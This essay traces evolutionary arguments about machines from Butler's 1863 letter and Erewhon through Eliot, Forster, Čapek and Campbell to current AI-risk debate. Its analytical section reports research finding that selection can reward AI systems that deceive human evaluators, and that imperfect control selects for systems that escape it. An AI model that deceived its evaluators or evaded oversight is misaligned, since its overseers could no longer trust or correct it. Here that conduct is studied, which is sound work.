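# Machine evolution arguments from nineteenth-century fiction to modern AI risk

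## What an evolutionary argument about machines claims

In an evolutionary argument about machines, the claim is that machines change from one generation to the next in much the same way as plants and animals, and that this could leave humanity dependent on them or replaced by them. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand, applied the theory to machines in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Novelists, mathematicians, engineers and, most recently, researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have since made their own versions of the argument. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, reviewed the versions that appeared before the late 1950s and found that most of the writers thought ever more intelligent machines would inevitably evolve.

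Whether machine evolution is inevitable, or happening at all, depends on what "evolve" means. In everyday speech, a car evolves when its manufacturer improves it. Many early writers also pictured evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Boudry and Friederich criticise them for this in *The Selfish Machine*. Biologists use the word in a narrower sense that doesn't imply progress.

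### Three conditions, none of them about living things

The usual statement of that narrower sense comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. In plain words, a population evolves by natural selection when

1. its members differ from one another (variation);
2. offspring take after their parents in the features that affect success (heredity);
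3. some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

The list does not require genes, cells or life. Lewontin pointed out that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as chromosomes, and concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". Nor does the list require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in relative numbers if one divides faster.

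One of Lewontin's examples involves no organism. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made copies, occasionally with mistakes, and under some conditions the altered copies multiplied faster than the original and took over the mixture.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined the mechanical equivalent a century earlier. In a talk to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867, which Taylor and Dorin quote, he described a machine with a brain of wheels and bands that "might make others like itself". The offspring would vary slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest. These machines would meet all three conditions for natural selection, and Marshall saw no obstacle to it because it "involves only purely mechanical agencies".

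Marshall's machine builds its own offspring, but machines can meet the conditions for evolution without doing so. An engineer who copies last year's engine with small changes supplies heredity and variation from outside. But a machine that builds perfect copies of itself multiplies without evolving, because every member of the population is the same. Taylor and Dorin, in their history *Self-Reproducing Machines*, therefore distinguish "standard-replicators", which make faithful copies, from "evo-replicators", whose copies carry heritable changes.

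AI models already meet the conditions to a fair degree. On the website Hugging Face, developers publish models that others download, adapt and republish. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models there and finds that members of a family significantly resemble one another. Developers also build on some models far more than on others, which is a form of differential reproduction.

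How much follows once the conditions hold is less clear. Lewontin in 1985 called them sufficient as well as necessary, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, went back over the standard wording and offered two replacements. The Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping from 1972 that applies to any population, makes one of the difficulties visible. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in roughly this form:

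change in the average of z = Cov(f/F, z) + D

Here z is any measurable feature, f is the number of offspring an individual leaves, F is the average of f, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance term is the effect of selection. If individuals with more z leave more offspring, average z goes up. D is the average difference in z between offspring and their parents, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring. If offspring tend to have lower z than their parents, D is negative and can cancel the effect of selection entirely, so that average z stays the same even though all three conditions hold.

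With perfect copying D is zero, and setting z equal to f gives a result of the statistician Ronald Fisher: average reproductive success rises each generation by its variance divided by its mean, and so can never fall. Harris shows that this need not hold when AI systems design their own successors. In a chain of programs where each designs exactly one successor, reproductive success can take any values, including a steady decline to zero. To restore the guarantee, Harris has to assume that success has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of leaving a line of unchanged copies of itself. Success then converges on the highest level the population can reach. But "success" means only the number of descendants, so a population can fit the theory exactly while its members become less useful or less safe.

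### Who selects, and what offspring inherit

Darwin prepared readers of the *Origin* for natural selection by starting with breeders. In artificial selection a breeder or buyer decides which variants to copy, whereas in natural selection some variants leave more copies without anyone choosing them. Lewontin's conditions cover both, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting what will evolve. Some breeders produced meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing, while breeders who wanted fighting dogs produced those.

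The way companies develop AI today can serve as an example of artificial selection in machines. Some of their methods run many rounds of variation and selection on a model or on the instructions given to it. Boudry calls this domestication in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people set the tests and control reproduction at every stage.

Natural selection among machines exists too, on a small scale. The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program for a simulated computer called Tierra and left it to multiply. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the copies mutated and competed for processor time and memory, and parasites evolved among their descendants. Ray built the environment but did not choose which programs survived. *Computational Life* (2024) describes experiments that began without a pre-written self-copier. Random programs interacted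 and modified one another, and self-copying programs tended to appear even though the experiments had no built-in measure of success.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the two arrangements "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI*. A market falls somewhere between them, because customers choose which products to buy but none of them chooses the direction in which an industry's products change over twenty years.

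Under Darwinian inheritance, parents pass on what they inherited, apart from random changes, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscle their parent built through work. Under Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, parents also pass on improvements they acquired during their lives. Biologists largely abandoned this idea for plants and animals, but it describes a good deal of software. For example, a developer who trains a language model further on legal documents and then copies the model also copies the new skill. Programs in Tierra do not learn, so their inheritance is Darwinian.

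*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in a model where the environment changes suddenly and only a small part of the population already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. With Darwinian inheritance, the population adapts only as that part spreads. If that part is zero, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. With Lamarckian inheritance, the others learn, and each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. If that fraction is 1%, half the gap is gone after 69 generations, even if no individual behaved correctly at the start.

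Lo and Zhao add another mechanism, "agent-directed evolution", in which individuals also try out several modified versions of themselves and keep the best before learning from it. This is faster still, but their full ranking from fastest to slowest (agent-directed, Lamarckian, Darwinian) holds only if learning is effective enough.

### Why the length of a generation matters

Small advantages compound like interest. Suppose that one machine in a million carries a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals. The ratio of the variant to its rivals starts at 1 to 999,999 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The variant makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, so the number of generations n satisfies 1.01ⁿ = 999,999, which gives

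n = ln(999,999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390.

With a 10% advantage the same sum gives about 145.

A variant that starts at one in a million with a 10% advantage needs about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population, and then only 48 more to reach half. Lo and Zhao call the delay from initial rarity the "seed penalty", and prove that for very rare variants the expected time grows with the logarithm of rarity divided by the growth advantage. Because of the logarithm, a variant that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, takes only about 50% longer.

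In calendar time the answer depends entirely on how long one round of copying takes:

| Length of a generation | Time to reach half, 1% advantage | Time to reach half, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly human) | 34,700 years | 3,600 years |
| 1 year | 1,390 years | 145 years |
| 1 day | 3.8 years | 145 days |
| 1 hour | 58 days | 6 days |
| 1 minute | 23 hours | 2.4 hours |

Times as short as those in the bottom row occur among molecules. In one experiment that Lewontin reports, an inhibitor slowed ordinary RNA to one doubling every 4.1 minutes, while a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. If both had kept up those rates, a mutant that started at one in a million would have made up half of the RNA in about 78 minutes. For this reason, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats the number of generations, rather than years, as the quantity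 to watch in AI.

The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that no better variant appears, and that the population is large enough for luck not to matter. A variant that exists in a single copy can disappear by chance before its advantage helps it spread. It is also unclear what counts as a generation in AI. Copying a file can take minutes, adapting an existing model may take hours or days, and developing a new flagship model takes a company months, so the same technology could belong in several rows of the table.

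### Four claims that need not go together

It is easy to slide from "machines evolve" to "machines will replace us". The slide passes over at least four claims:

1. Machines evolve.
2. They evolve faster than humans do.
3. The process escapes human choice.
4. Humans end up displaced by machines or dependent on them.

Machines could evolve slowly, if every generation needed ten years of engineering. They could also evolve very fast and remain under human control. In Harris's model, nobody controls which successors an AI system proposes, but people decide which proposals get computing power. They could keep deciding however fast the machines evolve, as long as they can still judge the results.

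The claim that the process escapes human choice has a strong form, in which machines copy themselves without permission, and a weak form, in which people keep choosing but get something they did not choose. Harris proves a case of the weak form, showing that if deceiving human evaluators gives a system more descendants than its real ability alone would, evolution increases both ability and deception. Lo and Zhao prove another, in which the test measures the wrong thing and a more extensive search only leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. These theorems about simplified populations show that breeders can get results they did not choose while still in control, but not how often this would happen. Müller and colleagues think it is a practical danger, and argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic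 failures.

People can become dependent on machines even when they choose freely at every step. A town can decide many times to rely a little more on electric power and eventually find that it cannot go back. Displacement can occur without evolution, since one powerful and badly designed system might cause it alone.

Writers have accepted different subsets of the four claims. Butler held that machines evolve through the people who make and use them, and that those people grow dependent on them. Fiction writers between 1879 and 1935, including George Eliot and E. M. Forster, mostly took the rise of the machines for granted and explored what it would do to people. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer writing in 1929, expected humans to direct the change themselves and to become partly mechanical. The mathematician John von Neumann argued formally that machines can reproduce and grow more complex,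 but his argument leaves open the questions of speed, control and displacement. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about learning machines that act too fast for their operators to correct, a danger that does not require a population of machines.

Theorists of technology have applied descent and selection to tools in general, and some have concluded that nobody steers technology as a whole. Those who treat ideas and machines as replicators, meaning things whose own features affect how many copies they leave, add that replicators can spread without benefiting the people who spread them. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that machines would displace humanity and welcomed it, while opponents either doubted the forecast or wanted to prevent the displacement. Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI risk then located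 the danger in the goals of a single powerful system, which could be dangerous even if machines did not evolve.

Hendrycks has since revived the view that competition will determine what AI systems are like, whatever any one designer intends. Boudry and Friederich answer that AI is still domesticated and will remain so as long as people control its reproduction. Müller and colleagues doubt that such control is reliable. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that let systems escape it.

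## Samuel Butler: machines that evolve through their human users

Writers noticed that machines were making machines before anyone connected this with evolution. In *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator looks over industrial Manchester and calls the sight of "machines making machines" the "mystery of mysteries", but Disraeli took the idea no further.

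In July 1860, less than a year after the *Origin* came out, Darwin's American friend Asa Gray used boats to explain the theory to readers of *The Atlantic*. The historical survey *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives the passage and describes it as perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and technology. In Gray's example, an owner fits an old boat with a new rig or rudder, which corresponds to variation. If boats could breed, they would pass on such changes as cattle do. People would choose the best sort for each purpose, the forms in between would fall out of use, and in time the original boat would have given rise to skiffs, scows and sloops. Gray called this natural selection, but it is closer to artificial selection because people do the choosing. His comparison was hypothetical, since boats do not breed, but three years later Samuel Butler argued that machines do breed,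 through people.

### The letter of 1863

Butler (1835–1902) took a degree at Cambridge, refused to become a clergyman and emigrated to New Zealand in 1859, where he farmed sheep. He read the *Origin* there, and in December 1862 he published a dialogue defending it in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. The dialogue took its examples from the colony, where settlers' cats had multiplied by eating the native quail. Butler's Darwinian speaker expects famine to kill the weaker cats once the prey runs short, much as a farmer culls a flock. The dialogue appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) with a note in which Darwin recommended it to an editor as a clear and accurate account of his theory.

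Butler's letter on machines, *Darwin Among the Machines*, followed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler took the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and compared it with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, to show that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants. He proposed that a "mechanical kingdom" was now arising, as the animal kingdom had arisen after the vegetable, and he hoped that somebody better qualified would sort machines into genera and species. "Subservience to the use of man", he wrote, plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants.

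In a footnote, Butler gave a small piece of evidence that machines descend from earlier forms. Tobacco pipes of the time had a useless little lump under the bowl. On early pipes this part was broad and flat, so a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts faster, though he added that people, unlike nature in the long run, sometimes make mistakes.

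Butler expected machines to become the dominant race as people gave them more power to regulate themselves, a power that would do for machines what intellect has done for humans. People would then live as horses and dogs live now. The machines would treat them well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. The letter is inconsistent about who would build new machines. Butler first writes that people will always produce them, but a few lines later he writes that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people would like nothing better than to see this happen. If it did, machines would lose most of their reason to treat people well.

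The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler adds that anyone who calls this impossible has only proved that people are already slaves. That doesn't follow, because a society can depend on its machines without being ruled by them, just as it depends on its wheat and cattle.

### Machines as limbs

Butler returned to England in 1864. According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, the satirical novel that made his name, he rewrote and enlarged the 1863 letter as "The Mechanical Creation", which appeared in a London paper, *The Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865. He then revised and expanded it again for the novel.

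Butler took the other direction in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), a reply to himself. It appeared in *The Press* on 29 July 1865, although he had written it before "The Mechanical Creation". The essay opens with remarks about a late glass of whisky, but in a covering letter reproduced on Darwin Online, Butler assured his correspondent that he had weighed almost every sentence and written the piece "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

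In it he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, for treating machines as living things that would one day triumph over humanity. He now argues that machines are extra limbs, and describes a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Chance and selection shaped the limbs of other animals without any forethought on the animals' part, whereas humans add to theirs deliberately. In his account, this began when an ape picked up a stick. Carrying sticks for millions of years accustomed its descendants to walking upright, and they then found the stick useful as a weapon and a lever. Handling things developed their minds, which enabled them to make better tools.

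Butler treats a person and their equipment as a single evolving unit. He calls people "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship" because each generation grows up among the tools that earlier ones left behind. *Babbage Meets Darwin* compares this to what biologists now call niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings in ways that then affect their own evolution.

Butler concludes that if machines are limbs, the main varieties of human being are the rich and the poor, and the Rothschild banking family are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He is partly joking, but the argument differs from his 1863 letter, which set all of humanity against all machines. Here, machines have owners, who gain power over people who have no machines.

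### The argument of "The Book of the Machines"

*Erewhon* came out anonymously in March 1872. Its narrator finds an unknown country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago, and chapters 23 to 25 contain his translation of the treatise that persuaded them to do it.

The treatise begins with the Earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer ignorant of science would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it. But consciousness did arise once from matter that lacked it, and its author sees no reason to suppose that animal minds are the last kind there will be.

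Butler answers readers who think machines are too mechanical to be conscious by comparing them with plants. One kind of plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it involves none, humans are descended from things with no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could likewise descend from unconscious ones. The one remaining obstacle is that machines seem to have no reproductive system.

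He argues that people are part of the machines' reproductive system. Red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. Butterflies produce butterflies only indirectly, through eggs and caterpillars, so it is no objection that thimbles do not make thimbles. An engine is more like a city than an animal, because specialised machines make each of its parts and a further process assembles them. It therefore does not matter that no steam engine has ever built another. Most ants and bees never breed, and machines may likewise leave breeding to a few specialised kinds.

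The treatise's author fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and observes that machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand. A steam engine already burns its own food, whereas a plough depends on what the ploughman or the horse has eaten. One engine still "hears" another's whistle only through its driver's ears, but the author imagines machines that hear by themselves and have a speech as intricate as ours. Engineers have since built both.

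He then considers an objection from people who expect to stay in charge, which is that machines exist only because they serve human wants, and any machine that stops being useful will die out. He accepts this but thinks it leads to the opposite conclusion. Animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. Anybody who fails to replace bad machines with better ones falls behind competitors and may be ruined. Every owner therefore has a reason to improve machines, whatever the effect on people in general. He points to the workers who already spend their whole lives tending machines.

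In Butler's argument, people could not simply stop using machines. If they lost every tool, all knowledge of mechanics and all the food that machines helped to make, humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few wretched survivors. Steam has let the population grow to a size that only steam can support, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food.

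Some of the author's compatriots accept the forecast but do not mind it. They say that the machines will need human servants and look after them, and that the change will be so gradual that nobody will feel humiliated. They also argue that most people will put up with any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The author has no real answer to this except that he is horrified at the thought of anything surpassing his race.

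Because destroying every machine would kill everyone, he asks for less than Butler had in 1863. He wants the Erewhonians to scrap the inventions of the last three hundred years, although he would prefer five hundred. After years of wrangling over whether to keep a mangle popular with washerwomen, they settle on 271 years, which is just long enough to include it. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

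### The reply, and what divides the two sides

Only one Erewhonian writer seriously tries to answer the case against machines, and Butler gives him the argument from "Lucubratio Ebria", some of it almost word for word. The writer calls man a "machinate mammal" who keeps some of his limbs outside his body. To him, a spade is a longer forearm, and a leg is only a better wooden leg than anyone can manufacture. The one serious danger he sees is that machines will even out people's powers, so that physically weak people survive and pass on their weakness until the human body becomes a mere vestige. In the novel this concern belongs to the machines' defender, though Taylor and Dorin present it as Butler's own concern about evolving machines.

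Both writers believe that people and machines shape each other, but they disagree about what is evolving. If it is the person together with their equipment, a better engine is simply an improvement to the person. If engines have their own line of descent, they can keep improving while their users become worse off. Calling a machine a limb does not settle which is happening. It would help to know whether people can still give up a machine that harms them. The point about steam counts against the defender here, because a country that relies on steam to feed itself cannot give up its engines as easily as a labourer can put down a spade.

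### Where the argument depends on analogy

Butler's claim that machines reproduce through people does not depend on his analogy with red clover, which needs bees to reproduce. Engineers copied engines with small changes, and customers bought more of some designs than of others, which is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.

The comparison with clover hides a weakness in the argument, which is that people have far more control over machines than bees have over clover. A bee carries pollen, but the instructions for making the next clover plant are in the seed. The instructions for making a steam engine are in the drawings and skills of engineers, who, unlike bees, can foresee consequences and change a design on purpose. "The Book of the Machines" argues that people will not use this control, because anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors. That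 is a claim about economics, and its truth does not depend on the comparison with clover.

Butler's argument is fairly strong as economics. Where a better machine gives its owner an advantage, no owner gains by refusing it alone. Owners may still be able to give up machines together, as the Erewhonians do, though they suffer terribly in the process. The remark that machines "serve that they may rule" adds only an intention to rule, which the argument does not need. Machines could come to rule without one if people copy the useful ones and then grow dependent on them.

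The argument from dependence also holds, but the six-week thought experiment overstates it. In that experiment people lose knives, clothing, stored food and all mechanical knowledge at once, so it doesn't show what would happen if they gave up one kind of machine over several decades. The treatise also compares the best thousand years of machines with the average pace of animal life, then assumes that machines will keep improving at the same rate. Competition is a reason to expect further improvement, but it doesn't show how fast that improvement will be.

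The reasoning about consciousness is the weakest part of the treatise. It shows only that conscious machines are possible. Consciousness arose once, over an immense time, but that is little evidence that it will arise again, let alone in engines. The rest of the argument does not require machines to be conscious, since people can depend just as heavily on unconscious ones. George Eliot, whom Butler suspected of having "cribbed" *Erewhon*, imagined a world of machines without consciousness in 1879.

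### Was it satire?

Several of the first reviewers read the machine chapters as mocking Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872. He professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in a different book, which he would not name.

Butler had already told Darwin privately that he had Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) in mind when he put the machine argument in *Erewhon*. In the letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project lists as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the idea that machines will supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurdity plausible. He had kept quiet about the *Analogy* partly because *Erewhon*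 already contained as much heresy as it could bear. In *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he told Darwin that the new preface cleared him of having intended any "villainy by the machines".

The novel supports what Butler told Darwin, which one might otherwise discount because Butler wanted Darwin's good opinion. The treatise's author argues that humans may descend from things without consciousness, but at the end he says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors, a million years ago, had been anything but human. An admirer of Darwin is unlikely to have meant that seriously. The narrator also remarks that the Erewhonians readily sacrifice common sense to logic, and then tells how a prophet persuaded them to stop eating meat.

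Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, thinks it very unlikely that Butler meant to ridicule evolution, but notes that critics keep reviving the charge. At the other extreme, *Babbage Meets Darwin* assumes that the treatise represents Butler's own thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the letter of 11 May. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, describes a satirist "captured by a serious thought". That seems right at least about the idea of machines as limbs. In the 1901 preface, Butler traced his later book *Life and Habit* back to the article that presented this idea, and called the book's theory "quite sound".

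Butler's theory was Lamarckian. Allen explains that Butler came to believe that variations arise from what creatures need and try to do, and that memory carries the results from parent to offspring, whereas Darwin left variation largely to chance. In Kerrigan's summary, Butler held that an embryo makes its limbs as purposefully as a craftsman makes a tool. This reversed his approach of 1863, when he had described tools as if they were animals.

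Butler probably did not believe his forecast when he published it, but he did believe that people and their machines develop together. Whether he believed the forecast matters more to his biography than to the argument. He claimed to have planted a flaw in the argument, a misuse of analogy. This flaw is easy to find in the passages on potatoes and clover, but it weakens the passages on competition and steam much less, so later readers could take those seriously whatever Butler had intended. Alan Turing referred to him in 1951 when discussing machines more intelligent than people.

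### Marshall's machine needs no users

Alfred Marshall's talk "Ye Machine", from about 1867, describes a machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself. Marshall was trying to find out how much of the mind is mechanical. Raffaelli's *Marshall's Early Philosophical Notebook* quotes his recollection that his intellectual home until about 1871 was "Mental Science".

Marshall therefore spent most of the talk on how the machine would learn. Whenever two of its wheels turn at the same time, it connects them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band. Eventually, turning one wheel turns the other unless some force resists, and the machine has associated two things that tend to occur together. It can also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall called this set of wheels the Cerebellum and added a second, the Cerebrum, which lets the machine work through a series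 of future events before it acts. He thought a machine with both could learn language, arithmetic and geometry.

In Marshall's account, natural selection among the copies is another source of instincts. He thought it might also give the machines the ability to cooperate and communicate, and even sympathy and moral character. A sufficiently powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to humans and dig for coal where nobody had heard of any.

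Unlike Butler's machines, which multiply because people find them useful, Marshall's multiply if they can keep themselves running, so a machine of no use to anybody could still do well. The objection that useless machines die out, which the treatise in *Erewhon* answers at length, therefore does not apply to them. Nor does the process depend on commercial competition or on people failing to agree. Marshall also separated learning from evolution. He attributed the differences between copies to accident, which makes the inheritance Darwinian, although a machine that copied its tightened bands along with its wheels would pass on what it had learned.

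This left Marshall without the kind of evidence Butler had, factories where people and machines were already building engines together. For the crucial step, the making of a copy, Marshall only cited the theologian William Paley's imagined watch that produced other watches. Very few people heard his talk, and it was not published until 1994.

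## Fiction about machine successors, 1879 to 1935

Over the seventy years after Marshall's talk, novelists, playwrights and magazine writers brought the idea of machine successors to a much larger public. In their stories, machines improve, learn to do without people and sometimes build other machines, while people grow feeble or disappear. Several of the writers used the word "evolution", but in most of the stories the machines change because somebody designs them better or simply because time passes, not because of natural selection among them.

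### Displacement without consciousness

George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* is a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a book of essays narrated by a fictional scholar. Theophrastus has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins one at a time and separates out the underweight ones, and he wonders whether such machines will one day replace humans. The machine was real, and the Bank had used it regularly since 1866, according to Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

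His friend Trost tells him not to worry. Trost sees machines as extra limbs that need people to build them, feed them and read their results, so "When we cease, they cease." The machines' defender in *Erewhon* had said much the same.

Theophrastus is less sure, because machines need less attention as they improve and every invention has effects its inventor did not foresee. One day, by design or by accident, a machine might find its own materials, repair its own wear and reproduce by splitting or budding. By then most people would have grown weak from having nothing to do, and the few remaining thinkers would have worn out their nerves trying to keep up. At that point, he says, "natural selection must drive men altogether out of the field".

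He has in mind selection between machines and people, as when one species displaces another. He doesn't discuss some machines leaving more copies than others, and his forecast doesn't require machines to differ.

Butler's treatise had argued that machines might become conscious. Theophrastus thinks they would do better without consciousness, which he calls "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things". He imagines a planet of unconscious machines that carry on "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions". Machines could then take over everything people do, with no one left to experience it. But he calls consciousness both idle and a burden, and it can't easily be both, since something with no effects cannot slow anybody down (though whatever produces it in the brain might).

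This should not be read as Eliot's own forecast, since Theophrastus ends by saying that nobody really holds these ideas. Small reads the chapter as a parody of writing about the future in which neither man reasons well, and complains that Theophrastus jumps from an unknown process to a confident conclusion. The complaint is fair about reproduction, because Theophrastus offers no mechanism for it. It applies less to the other half of his argument, that people weaken because machines leave them too little to do.

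Eliot may have reached these ideas without Butler, although he suspected otherwise. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally. Her title alludes to *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Before Butler was known to be the author of *Erewhon*, many readers took it for a sequel to Bulwer-Lytton's novel.

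### Dependence and decay

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people weaken in much the way Theophrastus expected, but no machine outlives them. Everybody lives underground in identical rooms and gets food, air, music and conversation by pressing buttons. A single worldwide Machine supplies all this, and its Mending Apparatus keeps the rest of it in repair. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better people know their own duties, the less they understand anyone else's.

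Two changes then make it harder to turn back. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anybody objects. People also begin to worship the Machine, which makes criticising it dangerous. Forster writes that the committee in charge merely announced these changes, under a pressure "which came no one knew whither".

Faults appear gradually. The music develops a sighing noise, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain at first and then get used to it. When the beds stop arriving, however, they cannot adapt to going without sleep, and the responsible committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, which nobody knows how to do. The communication system fails, then the light and the air, and the inhabitants die.

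Unlike Butler's steam-fed population, Forster's people are trapped because they have forgotten how their world works. This dependence is harder to notice, since everything seems fine as long as the repairs continue. It is also less complete than the inhabitants believe. Vashti, the lecturer at the story's centre, is sure that nobody can live on the surface, but her son Kuno has met people who do, and those people survive the collapse.

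Selection in the story acts on the humans. Officials examine every infant and kill those who seem likely to become too strong, and they refuse Kuno permission to have a child. This is artificial selection for people who suit the Machine, and it produces something like the domesticated humans of Butler's 1863 letter. The Machine itself has no rivals and no offspring. Forster's characters speak of it evolving new tubes and "nerve-centres", but they mean only that it becomes more elaborate.

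Forster was answering more hopeful writers. NYU's *The Machine Stops*, a short commentary, quotes him calling the story a "counterblast" to one of H. G. Wells's heavens. The American writer John W. Campbell, later an influential magazine editor, also wrote about human decline, but his machines keep working. In *Twilight*, Campbell (1934) describes a traveller from the year 3059 who goes some seven million years into the future and walks into a city that has stood empty for at least 150,000 years. The taxis start at once and a restaurant serves him fresh food.

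The surviving humans live elsewhere. They are kind, gentle and extremely clever, but they have lost their curiosity. One of them does difficult integrals in his head to help the traveller get home, though only because the traveller asks. They once had thinking machines, but somebody switched them off, and nobody remembers how to restart them. In a city of 100,000 people, one child is born each month. Even if everyone lived for three thousand years, as some do, twelve births a year would sustain a population of only 36,000.

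The machines in *Twilight* illustrate reproduction without evolution. When one wears out, a service truck brings an identical replacement, so millions of years of copying leave the machines unchanged. No other animal can take humanity's place, because people have exterminated them all, beginning with pests and ending with fish. Before leaving, the traveller restarts five of the thinking machines, connects them and orders them to build "A curious machine," meaning one with the curiosity that humanity has lost.

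Campbell tried a different ending in "The Machine" (*Astounding*, February 1935). Taylor and Dorin summarise the plot in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* (2020). A human-like people on another planet build a thinking machine and set it to making better versions of itself. The resulting machine provides for all their needs, and they gradually lose their intelligence, their manners and the ability to look after themselves, and treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently. The people escape dependence only because the machine is wise enough to leave. Forster's city dies from much the same loss of support, so Campbell has to assume that people can relearn the old skills in time.

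### Who holds the instructions

Machines that build one another are rare in these stories of decay and, when they appear, stay in the background. The Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy made them central in *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), a continuation of *Gulliver's Travels*. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, knows of no significant work between Eliot's and this one that is explicitly about machine self-reproduction. Gulliver reaches a planet of musical machines that build their equals in a vast factory. Six or seven of them work on each new machine and inspect every part, so that it has no faults. Such careful copying would leave natural selection very little variation to act on.

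Karinthy's machines control their own factory, so nobody can stop them reproducing. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company mass-produces robots from artificial flesh as cheap workers, leaving out feelings and the ability to have children. The robots do most of the work in the factory, including making more robots, but making them requires a secret formula for the living material. The founder wrote the formula down before he died, and the human managers keep it in a safe.

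One of the scientists experiments with robots that can feel pain and irritation. The robots come to despise their masters and rise against them, at a time when people have inexplicably almost stopped having babies. The last humans are besieged in the factory and can bargain only with the formula, without which the robots will wear out one by one and leave no successors. But the director's wife has burned the manuscript. The robots win, and the play's only hope of another generation is two robots who have fallen in love.

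Unlike the bees in Butler's comparison, engineers hold the instructions for the next generation, and Čapek's plot depends on this. His robots can do all the work of building new robots, but they cannot reproduce without the instructions. People can therefore keep some control over the robots even if they are weaker and do none of the work. But the instructions can be stolen or copied, and people lose this control once the robots have them. The robots in Joseph Kelleam's story "Rust" (1939) also fail to reproduce. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, they outlive humanity and try to design and build more of their kind before corrosion destroys them.

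The robots in *R.U.R.* are made on a production line from a single recipe, and they revolt because one scientist's experiment changes them. The play contains no selection among robots.

### Machines that design their offspring

Writers next gave machines the knowledge as well as the labour needed to reproduce. Edmond Hamilton came close in "The Metal Giants" (1926), where an artificial brain escapes from its inventor's laboratory and builds huge metal fighters to serve it, but never builds another brain. The machines in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* printed in September 1929, do make their own kind. Taylor has found no earlier magazine story about the evolution of machines over very long periods.

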